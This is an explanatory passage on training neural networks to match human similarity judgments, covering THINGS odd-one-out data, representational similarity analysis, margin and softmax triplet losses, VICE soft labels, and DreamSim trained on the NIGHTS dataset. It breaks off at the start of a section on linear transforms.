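# Training neural networks on human similarity judgments with triplet and representational-similarity losses

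## Embedding geometry and human similarity judgments

Training a neural network on human similarity judgments means adjusting it so that the distances between its internal representations agree with how similar people find the same things. The judgments come from simple tasks such as the triplet odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Researchers turn many such answers into a loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and apply it to a network already trained on another task, usually labeling photographs or matching them with captions. Cognitive scientists want such networks as models of human concepts, and engineers hope that a more human arrangement of concepts will help a network on new tasks. Most of the work concerns vision. In this literature, "human alignment" means agreement with people's similarity judgments, not with human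 values.

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, distinguishes measuring alignment from increasing it. Measurement has to come first, because a triplet or representational-similarity loss is a measure of agreement that a computer can optimise.

### Embeddings and the arrangement of concepts

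An embedding is the vector, a list of numbers, by which a network represents an input. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers just before it computes its class scores, and those numbers are the usual choice of embedding. The standard way to compare two embeddings $x$ and $y$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x^\top y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

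Cosine similarity is computed by multiplying two embedding vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have cosine similarity 1 because they point the same way. The value is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles. The embedding geometry is the pattern of these values over many inputs. The backbone is the pretrained network that produces the embeddings and that later training modifies.

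Ordinary training determines only part of the embedding geometry. A classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for labelled photographs, computes a probability for every class, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one. Each training step lowers the score of every wrong class in proportion to its current probability. If a photograph of a husky gets probability 0.3 for "malamute" and one in a million for "fire engine", almost all of the correction separates huskies from malamutes. The loss barely depends on where fire engines lie relative to huskies, or on whether trout lie any closer. Contrastive objectives work similarly. They pull together the embeddings of two crops of one photograph, or of a photograph and its caption, and push away the other items in the batch. In the common softmax form, the push is strongest on items that are already close.

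This informal argument does not show that coarse structure is missing, since categories that share parts and textures will tend to share features anyway. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) make a similar informal argument about language models, whose training mostly separates the likely next words from one another. For vision, they collected *Levels*, a dataset of odd-one-out answers from 473 people on three types of triplet. They scored pretrained networks by odd-one-out accuracy, which is the share of triplets on which the network's choice matches the human choice, with one third expected from guessing.

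On triplets from broadly different categories, the networks scored 36% to 57%, compared with 62% agreement among people. On triplets that test the boundary between two classes, classifiers and image-text networks scored 82% to 94%, compared with 89% among people. On triplets from within a single category, most networks scored 46% to 58% and the best scored 63%, compared with 66% among people. Networks therefore get class boundaries right, but most do not do well on fine similarities within a category, so the common summary that they get local structure right and global structure wrong is only partly correct. They do agree poorly with people about how broad categories relate. In one standard classifier, for example, images of lizards lie close to images of some plants and fruits that share their texture, colour or background.

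Researchers also dispute whether networks agree with each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with the width of the embeddings even when two representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, networks still agreed on which items are neighbours, but most of the apparent growth in global agreement disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that this comparison mixed up the scale of the structure with the kind of structure. It argues that networks also converge on which items are related at the global scale, but much less on exact distances. On both accounts, ordinary training only weakly determines the distances. Neither result concerns agreement with people, but both fit the idea that human judgments could set those distances.

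### Collecting similarity judgments

In the classical method, pairwise rating, a person sees two items and rates their similarity on a scale. Covering every pair of $n$ items takes $n(n-1)/2$ ratings, which is 45 for ten items and 4,950 for a hundred. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) also point out in *Inverse MDS* that a person's sense of what a "4" means can drift over a long session because earlier ratings are out of sight.

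In the multi-arrangement task, a person drags pictures around a screen so that similar ones lie close together. Each drag records many judgments at once, but a flat screen can show only two dimensions of similarity, and the distances between crowded items are unreliable. The person therefore arranges everything once and then arranges subsets that an algorithm picks, typically items that were placed close together. A person given only faces, for example, can spread them over the whole screen. Because the scale changes from one arrangement to the next, the algorithm uses only the ratios between distances within each arrangement and combines them into one dissimilarity estimate for every pair.

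In the triplet odd-one-out task, people pick the item least like the other two, so they need no rating scale. The answer is obvious for some triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. The third item provides a context for comparing the other two, and can change the answer. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports an example from a variant of the task, in which people pick which of two materials is more like a reference. They judged chrome similar to moonstone when the third material was paper, but dissimilar when it was tin. Averaging over many third items gives a similarity that doesn't depend on any particular context. Each choice among three items carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, so the method needs a great many answers.

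Similarity tasks differ in what they measure. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of them, with 100 online participants for each. For photographs of natural objects, tasks scored by reaction time mostly captured visual features, sorting tasks mostly captured meaning, and choice tasks captured both. The differences between tasks were smaller for abstract shapes. A network that matches odd-one-out answers therefore reflects one weighting of visual and semantic similarity, and other tasks may weight them differently.

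### THINGS and the similarity matrix

Most training in this field uses one collection of human judgments about THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts, all concrete nouns of American English, with 26,107 photographs. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released these judgments, 4.70 million odd-one-out responses from 12,340 people, in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out, with no instruction on what should make an item odd. They were paid ten cents for twenty trials, and the median response took under three seconds. The researchers excluded about 15% of the raw responses because the workers had answered too fast, answered too repetitively or reported their own age inconsistently.

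The task used one photograph per concept, so in these data a new image is also a new concept. The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the 4.70 million responses cover fewer than one in two hundred of them. Each pair of objects appeared about eight times on average.

A similarity matrix is a table with one row and one column per item, whose entries give the similarity of every pair. For odd-one-out answers the natural entry is the probability that people keep two items together, averaged over the possible third items:

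$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k\neq i,j}P(k\text{ is the odd one out}\mid i,j,k)$$

With a small set of items, researchers can estimate similarity by counting. For each pair of objects $x$ and $y$, *From photos to sketches* computes the share of trials containing both in which the third object was the odd one out. THINGS has eight observations per pair, so counting would give a very coarse matrix. Hebart, Contier and their co-workers instead fitted a statistical model that gives each object a short list of non-negative weights, tuned so that neither of two objects with similar weights is likely to be the odd one out. The fit kept 66 interpretable dimensions, such as "colourful" and "animal-related", and predicted 64.1% of held-out responses. Each entry in the matrix is the model's probability that neither object in the pair is the odd one out, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects.

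A network's similarity matrix is easier to get. It takes one pass over the images and a cosine for every pair.

### Comparing two matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their similarity matrices. It lists the entries on one side of each matrix's diagonal, so that each pair of items counts once, and computes the correlation between the two lists. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry* that this avoids having to match the parts of one system with the parts of the other. Researchers can use RSA without deciding which unit in a network corresponds to which brain cell or aspect of a person's judgment, as long as both systems respond to the same items.

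An invented example with four items shows what the number captures. Rank the six pairs from most similar (1) to least similar (6):

| Pair | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 1 | 1 |
| dog, salmon | 2 | 5 |
| wolf, salmon | 3 | 6 |
| dog, truck | 4 | 3 |
| wolf, truck | 5 | 4 |
| salmon, truck | 6 | 2 |

The network places the wolf nearest the dog, as people do, but it also places the salmon next to the truck, perhaps because both are long and shiny. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.03. Odd-one-out accuracy on the same items is 50%, because the network agrees with people only on the two of the four triplets that contain both dog and wolf. That the network got this close pair right can't be seen from either score alone. In a large and varied collection, most pairs contain items from different categories, so an RSA score over all pairs mostly reflects how the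 broad categories are arranged.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating ranks rather than raw values because there is seldom reason to expect a linear relation between two systems' distances. When a model predicts many ties, they prefer Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>, which counts the pairs of entries that both matrices put in the same order. Otherwise, they accept the more common Spearman correlation. A score also needs a baseline, and Gröger and colleagues include RSA among the measures whose chance level can depend on embedding width and the number of items. To estimate that level, they shuffle the items of one system many times and compute the scores that arise when there is no real correspondence.

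Because people disagree about triplets, model accuracy has a noise ceiling, which is the best score a model can be expected to reach. Suppose that for the knife, the table and the candelabra, 60% of people pick the table, 30% the candelabra and 10% the knife. A model that gives one answer per triplet can match at most 60% of these responses. To estimate the ceiling for the original THINGS responses, researchers gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and averaged the share of the most popular answer, which came to about 67%. Later sets of repeated triplets gave 68% to 69%. This method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because the leading answer in a finite sample tends to look more popular than it is.

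When Hebart and colleagues showed a person the same triplet twice, the two answers matched 86% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their first answer. Still, much of what looks like noise in the pooled data seems to be stable differences between people.

For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. The upper bound correlates each person's matrix with the average of everyone's, including that person's, and the lower bound leaves that person out of the average. *Levels* also uses a leave-one-out estimate, matching each person's answers against the majority of the others. Some networks exceed it, including a large classifier that scored 93.7% on class boundaries, compared with 89.2% for humans. These networks agree with the majority more often than a typical person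 does, because the human figure includes each individual's slips and peculiarities.

### What pretrained networks have in common with people

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) applied these measures to several dozen pretrained vision networks, and most later training methods start from their findings. They used the first 1.46 million THINGS responses, from 5,301 people. For each triplet, they computed the three pairwise cosine similarities and treated the image outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. They repeated the analysis with RSA on two multi-arrangement datasets of 118 and 144 images, each from 20 participants.

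The networks varied in architecture, size, training data and objective. Some had learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in its 1,000-class version or a larger 21,000-class one. Others had learned without labels, or from captions, or from about three billion labelled photographs held by Google. A selection of the results:

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out, raw | Odd-one-out, after linear transformation |
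|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 71.6% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| NASNet-L | ImageNet labels | 80.8% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-50, cosine softmax | ImageNet labels | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | ImageNet, no labels, contrastive | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | ImageNet, no labels, non-contrastive | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels, 1,000 classes | 77.7% | 38.3% | 50.5% |
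| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels, 21,000 classes | 83.8% | 44.6% | 56.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | images with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | three billion labelled photographs | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Across all networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and raw odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. VGG-16, an old design, did as well on the odd-one-out task as NASNet-L, which is nine points better at classification. The number of parameters did not matter either. To test whether the triplet format itself hides the difference between good and bad networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues built control triplets from the 20 coarse categories of CIFAR-100, another labelled image set, so that the category labels determined the right answer. On those triplets, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. Better classifiers are therefore better at sorting images into a given set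 of broad categories, but not at predicting which similarities people notice.

How well a network matched human judgments depended a good deal on its training objective. In one comparison of ResNet-50 networks that differed only in loss and regularisation, all classified ImageNet with 77% to 78% accuracy, but their raw odd-one-out accuracy ranged from 45.8% with label smoothing, which softens the training labels, to 52.8% with a cosine-based softmax. Among networks trained without labels, contrastive ones, which push different images apart, matched human judgments better than those that only pull views of the same image together. SimCLR, for example, was five points more accurate than SwAV on human judgments despite being five points less accurate on ImageNet.

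Training data mattered too, though the raw scores obscure it. CLIP, trained on images and captions, scores below VGG-16 at first and well above it only after the linear transformation reported in the last column of the table. This transformation multiplies every embedding by one square matrix $W$, fitted to make the human answers as probable as possible, with a penalty that keeps its entries small. Before fitting $W$, the researchers assigned two thirds of the objects to training and one third to testing, and discarded every triplet that mixed the two groups. Only about 433,000 of the 1.46 million triplets remained for training and 54,000 for testing, but the scores in the last column come from objects that were not used to fit $W$.

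Agreement rose, often by ten points or more. It also rose on both multi-arrangement datasets, although the fitting used none of their judgments. A linear transformation can only stretch, shrink, rotate and mix directions that the embedding already has, so it cannot add information about an image. Much of the information people use to judge similarity must therefore have been in the embeddings already, but with the wrong weight in the distances. This was especially true of the image-text networks.

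Even after linear transformation, image-text networks and the largest classifier levelled off at 60% to 61.5%, below the 64% of a statistical model fitted directly to the responses and the ceiling of 67%. Concept dimensions related to animals and food were easy to recover, while those related to sport or royalty were much harder. The image-text networks performed almost equally well despite having seen anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more data of the same kind would not close the gap and that training might need other supervision. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not demonstrate it, because they tested only linear transformations and pretrained networks differ in many uncontrolled ways. Later results on *Levels* point the same way, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which handle images and text together, did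 about as well as the better pretrained vision networks or slightly better.

### Levels of held-out test

"It works on held-out data" can mean at least five things in this field, and they are far from equivalent.

The easiest test uses new judgments on items that already appeared in training. The 66-dimensional model of THINGS does well on this test, predicting 64.1% of judgments correctly against a ceiling near 68%. But that model is a table of weights for 1,854 photographs, so it can't make predictions about any others. Testing a model on unseen items requires splitting the data by object, as the 2022 study did, because a random split of triplets would put the same photographs in both the training and test sets.

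Unseen items usually share the training data's task, type of participants and style of photograph, while other judgment datasets change some of these. The gain on the two multi-arrangement sets is therefore good evidence that the transformation learned more than the quirks of odd-one-out answers on Mechanical Turk. The gain may not extend to every other measure of similarity, because reaction-time tasks and sorting tasks differ considerably in what they capture.

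An embedding geometry that matches human similarity judgments does not necessarily help with downstream tasks, such as classifying images or estimating depth. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on frozen embeddings. In the 2022 study, the final class scores of networks trained with ordinary softmax cross-entropy agreed with human judgments better than the layer just before them did. But when the researchers trained linear classifiers on both layers of 16 networks, over 12 image datasets, the earlier layer did better in nearly every case. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues cites a finding by Sucholutsky and Griffiths that networks with very high or very low human alignment learned new tasks from few examples better than networks in between.

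Shifted data are even harder. A probe's training and test images usually come from the same source, so it can rely on regularities, such as a typical background, that are absent from other data. The BREEDS benchmarks draw training and test images from different subpopulations of each class, so a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people mostly get right. A new geometry could raise accuracy on an ordinary test split without improving it on BREEDS or ImageNet-A.

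## Triplet losses built from human choices

Odd-one-out accuracy makes a poor training loss because it changes only when the network's choice on some triplet changes. A small adjustment to the weights usually leaves every choice the same, so the gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent can't use it. A triplet loss instead varies smoothly with the distances among the three items.

If a person sees items $i$, $j$ and $k$ and picks $j$ as the odd one out, the choice implies that $s_{ik}>s_{ij}$ and $s_{ik}>s_{jk}$, where $s$ is similarity (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026, *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*). The choice doesn't show whether $j$ is closer to $i$ or to $k$.

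A network might produce cosine similarities of 0.6 for $ij$, 0.5 for $ik$ and 0.2 for $jk$. Its most similar pair is $ij$, so its odd one out is $k$, and it gets the triplet wrong. It violates one inequality by 0.1 and satisfies the other by 0.3. The losses below differ in how they penalize this small error.

### The margin loss

The margin loss handles one inequality at a time. It needs an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that should lie near the anchor, and a negative $n$ that should lie farther away:

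$$L=\max\bigl(0,\;d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $m$ is the margin, the amount by which the negative must be farther from the anchor than the positive. *FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition system, used this loss with two photographs of the same person as the anchor and positive, and a photograph of someone else as the negative. Training on similarity judgments uses the same formula, but a person chooses which item is the positive.

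With distance defined as 1 − cosine and a margin of 0.2, the loss in the example depends on which item is the anchor. If $i$ is the anchor, the positive $k$ is at distance 0.5 and the negative $j$ is at 0.4, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3. If $k$ is the anchor, the positive $i$ is at 0.5 and the negative $j$ is at 0.8. Then 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.1, which is negative, so the loss is 0.

The asymmetry arises because the loss tests a different inequality for each anchor. The network violates the inequality for anchor $i$ but satisfies the one for anchor $k$ by more than the margin. If only $k$ were used as the anchor, the network would learn nothing from a triplet it gets wrong. The loss for odd-one-out answers should therefore sum the terms for both anchors. The odd item $j$ can't be an anchor because nobody said which of the other two it resembles more. The alternative is a task with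 a natural anchor, in which people say which of two pictures is more like a reference.

When the loss is above zero, its slope is −1 with respect to the anchor-positive cosine and +1 with respect to the anchor-negative cosine, no matter how far the triplet falls short of the margin. Gradient descent therefore turns the anchor and positive towards each other, and the anchor and negative away from each other. Once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by the full margin, the gradient is zero for all three items.

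How far each vector moves also depends on the cosine itself, whose gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \cos(x,y)}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(\frac{y}{\|y\|}-\cos(x,y)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right)$$

The length of this gradient is the sine of the angle between $x$ and $y$, divided by the length of $x$. The sine is 0.8 for a pair at cosine 0.6, but only 0.14 at cosine 0.99. If two embeddings point in exactly the same direction, their similarity contributes no gradient, even when separating them would greatly reduce the loss. Long vectors also turn slowly, because the gradient is divided by their length. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024) adds that every step on a cosine loss lengthens the embeddings, because the gradient is at right angles to the vector. In its experiments on self-supervised pretraining, long vectors slowed learning, while the angle had a negligible effect.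 Fine-tuning on triplets is much shorter, so the slowdown may matter less there.

Because satisfied triplets contribute nothing, the FaceNet team selected hard ones. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (2020) calls a triplet hard when the anchor is more similar to the negative than to the positive, as with anchor $i$ above, and easy otherwise. Selecting hard triplets is sensible with class labels, which are mostly right, but riskier with human choices. Roughly a third of the THINGS responses differ from the most popular answer to their triplet, and a search for triplets where the network disagrees with the recorded answer would turn up many of these responses.

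### The softmax likelihood

The softmax loss uses both inequalities at once. It treats the three similarities as scores and converts them into the probability that each pair is the most similar one. For the pair $ik$ this is

$$q_{ik}=\frac{\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)+\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)+\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)}$$

The loss is the negative log probability of the pair the person kept together, averaged over all answers. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, train on this loss with temperature $\tau$ fixed at 1.

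In the example, the exponentials of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 are 1.822, 1.649 and 1.221, which sum to 4.692. The human pair $ik$ gets probability 1.649 / 4.692 = 0.351, and the loss is −ln 0.351 = 1.046. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores become 6, 5 and 2. The probability falls to 0.265 and the loss rises to 1.327, because the wrong pair's lead grows from 0.1 to 1.

The slope of the loss with respect to each wrong pair's similarity is that pair's probability divided by the temperature. For the human pair it is $(q_{ik}-1)/\tau$, so the three slopes add up to zero. At temperature 1, training pulls $i$ and $k$ together with weight 0.65, pushes $i$ and $j$ apart with weight 0.39, and pushes $j$ and $k$ apart with weight 0.26. The odd item $j$ therefore moves away from both other items, and more strongly from $i$ because their similarity is too high.

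This gradient vanishes only when the human pair has probability 1, which can't happen with finite scores. With cosine similarity, even the best possible triplet, with cosine 1 for the human pair and −1 for the other two, has a probability of only 0.787 and a loss of 0.24 at temperature 1. Training would keep adjusting the network for triplets it could not improve. A low temperature solves this because the gradient fades once the human pair's cosine exceeds the others by several times $\tau$, so the temperature acts like a soft margin.

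Muttenthaler, Linhardt and their co-workers do not need a low temperature because they train on dot products, which have no upper limit. Doubling every embedding quadruples every dot product, which has the same effect as cutting the temperature to a quarter. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) explains that the gradient of a dot product can change a vector's length as well as its direction, unlike the gradient of a cosine, which can change only the direction. Training on dot products can therefore adjust the network's confidence by lengthening or shortening its embeddings.

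### Soft labels

So far the target has been one person's answer. A soft label replaces it with an estimate $p^*$ of how often people would choose each pair, and the loss becomes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p^*\log p^*-\sum_{\text{pairs}}p^*\log q$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the network, so training only affects the second. If $p^*$ gives one pair a probability of 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to each similarity is $(q-p^*)/\tau$. This is zero when the network's probabilities equal the human ones, so where people's choices are split, training moves the network's probabilities toward the same split.

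For illustration, suppose 50% of people would keep $ik$ together, 40% $ij$ and 10% $jk$. The table gives the value of each loss on the example triplet and its slope with respect to each cosine. A positive slope means training lowers the cosine.

| Loss | Value | Slope for $ij$ | Slope for $ik$ | Slope for $jk$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, anchor $i$ | 0.300 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Margin, anchor $k$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
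| Softmax, temperature 1 | 1.046 | +0.39 | −0.65 | +0.26 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 1.327 | +7.21 | −7.35 | +0.13 |
| Soft labels, temperature 1 | 0.093 | −0.01 | −0.15 | +0.16 |
| Soft labels, temperature 0.1 | 0.283 | +3.21 | −2.35 | −0.87 |

At temperature 1, the ordinary softmax loss pushes $i$ and $j$ apart, although 40% of people would pair them. The soft loss barely moves that pair and mostly separates $j$ from $k$, which hardly anyone would pair. At temperature 0.1, the network's predictions are overconfident, with a probability of only 0.01 for $jk$, so the soft loss pulls $j$ and $k$ slightly closer. The temperature sets how large a difference in cosine corresponds to a given degree of human agreement, so a poor choice can reverse the direction of training.

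A single answer identifies only $s_{ik}$ as the largest similarity. The three probabilities also rank $ij$ above $jk$ and determine the size of the gaps, because under the softmax model the difference between two similarities equals $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At temperature $\tau = 0.1$, matching the soft label requires the cosine for $ik$ to be 0.022 higher than for $ij$ and 0.161 higher than for $jk$.

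The ordinary softmax loss doesn't lose this information entirely. If many people answer the same triplet, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of the soft loss with the true shares. One answer gives a noisy sample of that gradient, so soft labels should help most where answers are scarce. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, reach a similar conclusion about class labels by counting how many comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z" a set of labels determines. Their formulas give 3,420 such comparisons for ten images and ten classes, counting class centres as items. Hard labels, which name one class per image, determine 180 of them, and soft labels determine 900. The advantage stops growing when there are many images per class. They also assume that a soft label costs about as many times more to collect as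 there are classes, so hard labels can still be the better choice.

With the margin loss, by contrast, the learned distances don't reflect the size of a majority, however many answers are collected. Suppose more than half of people judge the positive closer to the anchor, and the loss is averaged over everyone's answers. As long as the distance gap is below the margin, widening it lowers the average, because the loss falls on more answers than it rises on. Beyond the margin, widening the gap only raises the loss on the minority's answers. The average loss is therefore lowest when the gap equals the margin, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. This makes the margin loss best suited to judgments on which nearly everybody agrees.

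### How VICE estimates choice probabilities

The direct way to get soft labels is to ask several people the same question. Wang and colleagues had people compare images on a stated aspect, such as colour or pose. They collected five votes per question and trained with a softmax loss on the vote shares. But five votes give coarse shares and require five times as many answers. Most THINGS triplets have a single answer, so any probabilities have to come from a model.

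*VICE* (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings; Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives each object a list of weights, as the 66-dimensional model of THINGS does, but it learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. The standard deviation measures how uncertain the weight is. Each triplet has only one answer, but each object appears in about 2,400 of the roughly 1.5 million triplets used, and the model pools the evidence from all of them.

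To estimate the choice probabilities for a triplet, VICE goes through the following steps:

1. Draw a value for every weight from its normal distribution, $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and set negative values to zero.
2. Compute the dot products of the three pairs of objects and put them through the softmax.
3. Repeat this many times and average the probabilities.

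Training balances how well the sampled weights predict the answers against a prior, an assumption about the weights made before seeing any data. The prior is a mixture of two normal distributions centered on zero. The narrow "spike" covers dimensions irrelevant to an object, and the wide "slab" covers those that matter. After training, VICE drops any dimension on which five or fewer objects have a weight reliably above zero.

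In the paper that introduced *Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues averaged 50 such draws per triplet to turn the THINGS answers into soft labels for their teacher network. They report that the result predicts human uncertainty better than an earlier transformation fitted to single answers.

The quality of the soft labels depends on how well VICE matches real vote shares. On the 1,000 repeated triplets used to estimate the THINGS noise ceiling of 67%, VICE predicted 63.8% of choices. The average KL divergence between the human shares and its probabilities was 0.100, compared with 0.366 for guessing. Even a perfect model would have a divergence of about 0.04 by the usual approximation, because shares from 25 people are noisy, so some of VICE's divergence comes from sampling noise.

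VICE's Bayesian approach adds little when data are plentiful. SPoSE, an older model with the same softmax and non-negative weights but a single value for each weight, scored 63.7% and 0.103 on the full data, not significantly different from VICE. Most of the information in the soft labels must therefore come from pooling answers across triplets. With only 5% of the training data, though, SPoSE did barely better than chance while VICE stayed well above it. This would be the main reason to use VICE for a study smaller than THINGS. VICE also works on words, predicting 55.9% of choices on a set of 2,372 adjectives, against a ceiling of 60.7%.

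A VICE probability close to one third can have several causes. People may find the triplet hard, or groups of people may reliably give different answers, since the model assumes one representation for everybody. The model may also have too little data on an object, in which case averaging over uncertain weights flattens the probabilities. A network trained on these probabilities receives the same label in each case.

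### DreamSim and the NIGHTS dataset

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) applies the margin loss to judgments that nearly everyone shares, in order to train a perceptual metric, a number for how different two images look. Existing metrics such as LPIPS compare small patches and respond mostly to colour and texture, while THINGS compares objects from different categories. *DreamSim* is meant to capture the level in between, where two pictures of the same kind of thing differ in pose, layout, viewpoint or number of items.

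The NIGHTS dataset consists of synthetic images. The image generator Stable Diffusion made them from prompts of the form "An image of a" followed by a category from ImageNet or one of five other image datasets. Each triplet has a reference and two variants, all made from the same prompt. The dataset leaves out categories such as "man" and "baby", whose images tended to be malformed, so fewer than 0.5% of the images show human faces.

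Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the reference between two variants and chose the variant more similar to it. The reference is a natural anchor, so each answer gives one inequality and one margin-loss term. Each batch had 50 real questions, mixed in with ten checks in which one variant was identical to the reference and the other came from a different prompt. About 20% of the participants failed at least one check, and the researchers discarded all of those participants' answers.

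The selection started with 100,000 triplets and ran for ten rounds. Each round added a vote, and a triplet advanced only if all its valid votes so far agreed. After the second round 81,096 triplets remained, and after the tenth 20,019. The final triplets each had at least six unanimous votes, with an average of about seven. Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that are automatic and common to all observers, and they treat unanimity as the sign of this. The filter is good but imperfect, since a triplet on which only 80% of people agree will still collect seven matching votes about one time in five.

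They split the triplets at random into 15,941 for training, 1,958 for validation and 2,120 for testing. The backbones were four vision transformers: CLIP and OpenCLIP, trained with captions; DINO, trained on unlabelled ImageNet images; and MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. The triplet loss used 1 − cosine similarity as the distance and a margin of 0.05.

With so few triplets, retraining a whole backbone risks overfitting. Fu and colleagues got better results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

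$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 16, the value used here, $B$ is 768 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 768, so together they have 24,576 trainable weights. The correction can respond to only 16 directions in the layer's input. Across a whole backbone, about 0.67% of the parameters were trainable. The researchers also tried leaving the backbone unchanged and training a small network with one hidden layer on top of its embeddings.

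The table shows how often each model chose the same variant as people on the test triplets, where guessing gives 50%. The ensemble concatenates the embeddings of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP.

| Backbone | Pretrained | Small network on top | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 82.1% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| CLIP | 83.1% | 87.3% | 93.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| DINO | 90.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| Ensemble | 90.8% | 93.4% | 96.2% |

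DreamSim is the ensemble tuned with LoRA. The patch-based metric LPIPS reached 70.7% on the same test. LoRA was more accurate than the added network for every backbone, and with it OpenCLIP overtook DINO. The ensemble has only a small benefit after tuning. Over five training runs, the ensemble's accuracy averaged 95.9% and ranged from 95.1% to 96.3%, so its lead over OpenCLIP alone is not much larger than the variation between runs.

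These figures aren't comparable with the much lower scores, around 60%, that networks reach on THINGS, because NIGHTS has two options instead of three and its filter removed nearly all of the kind of disagreement that limits scores on THINGS. The test images were new, but they came from the same generator and the same kind of prompt as the training images. Because DreamSim was trained on unanimous answers, the size of its distances isn't tied to how many people would agree with them.

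### Which attributes DreamSim responds to

Fu and colleagues altered the test triplets and counted how often DreamSim still made the same choice. Flipping the reference image left to right had the least effect. Removing colour or shading changed more choices, and replacing the foreground with random noise changed more choices than replacing the background. They point out that these results describe only the metric, since people may be sensitive to other things.

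They also checked how often simple measures of similarity pick the same variant as DreamSim. On NIGHTS, foreground colour agreed with DreamSim on 71.7% of triplets, background colour on 65.4%, overall brightness on 59.4%, and estimated depth on 54.2%, which is barely above chance. On random triplets of ordinary photographs, overall colour agreed with DreamSim on 58.4%, compared with 55.8% for DINO and 54.1% for OpenCLIP, two of its backbones before tuning, and 65.3% for LPIPS. Tuning on human choices thus seems to have made DreamSim more sensitive to colour than these backbones, though still less sensitive than LPIPS.

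This emphasis on appearance comes partly from the design of NIGHTS. All three images in a triplet show the same category, so people can't choose by category. Tuning on NIGHTS lowers agreement with the THINGS judgments.

Researchers still use both the DreamSim metric and the NIGHTS data. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared several perceptual metrics on crops of textures, and DreamSim most consistently rated two crops of an original as closer than an original and an imitation. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) used 1,000 NIGHTS triplets for training, but had to remove near-duplicates first because the visual-similarity part of BLINK, its test benchmark, comes from the same source.

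DreamSim gives each pair of images a single distance, regardless of which aspect a person is comparing. When Wang and colleagues asked people to pick the odd one out based on a stated aspect, DreamSim's choice matched that of a randomly chosen person 50.5% of the time, while two people's choices matched 67.5% of the time.

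## Linear transforms that keep the original neighbours

Tuning a backbone with LoRA means running images through the whole network at every training step. A cheaper method freezes the network and learns only a matrix $W$ and a bias vector $b$, which turn each embedding $x$ into

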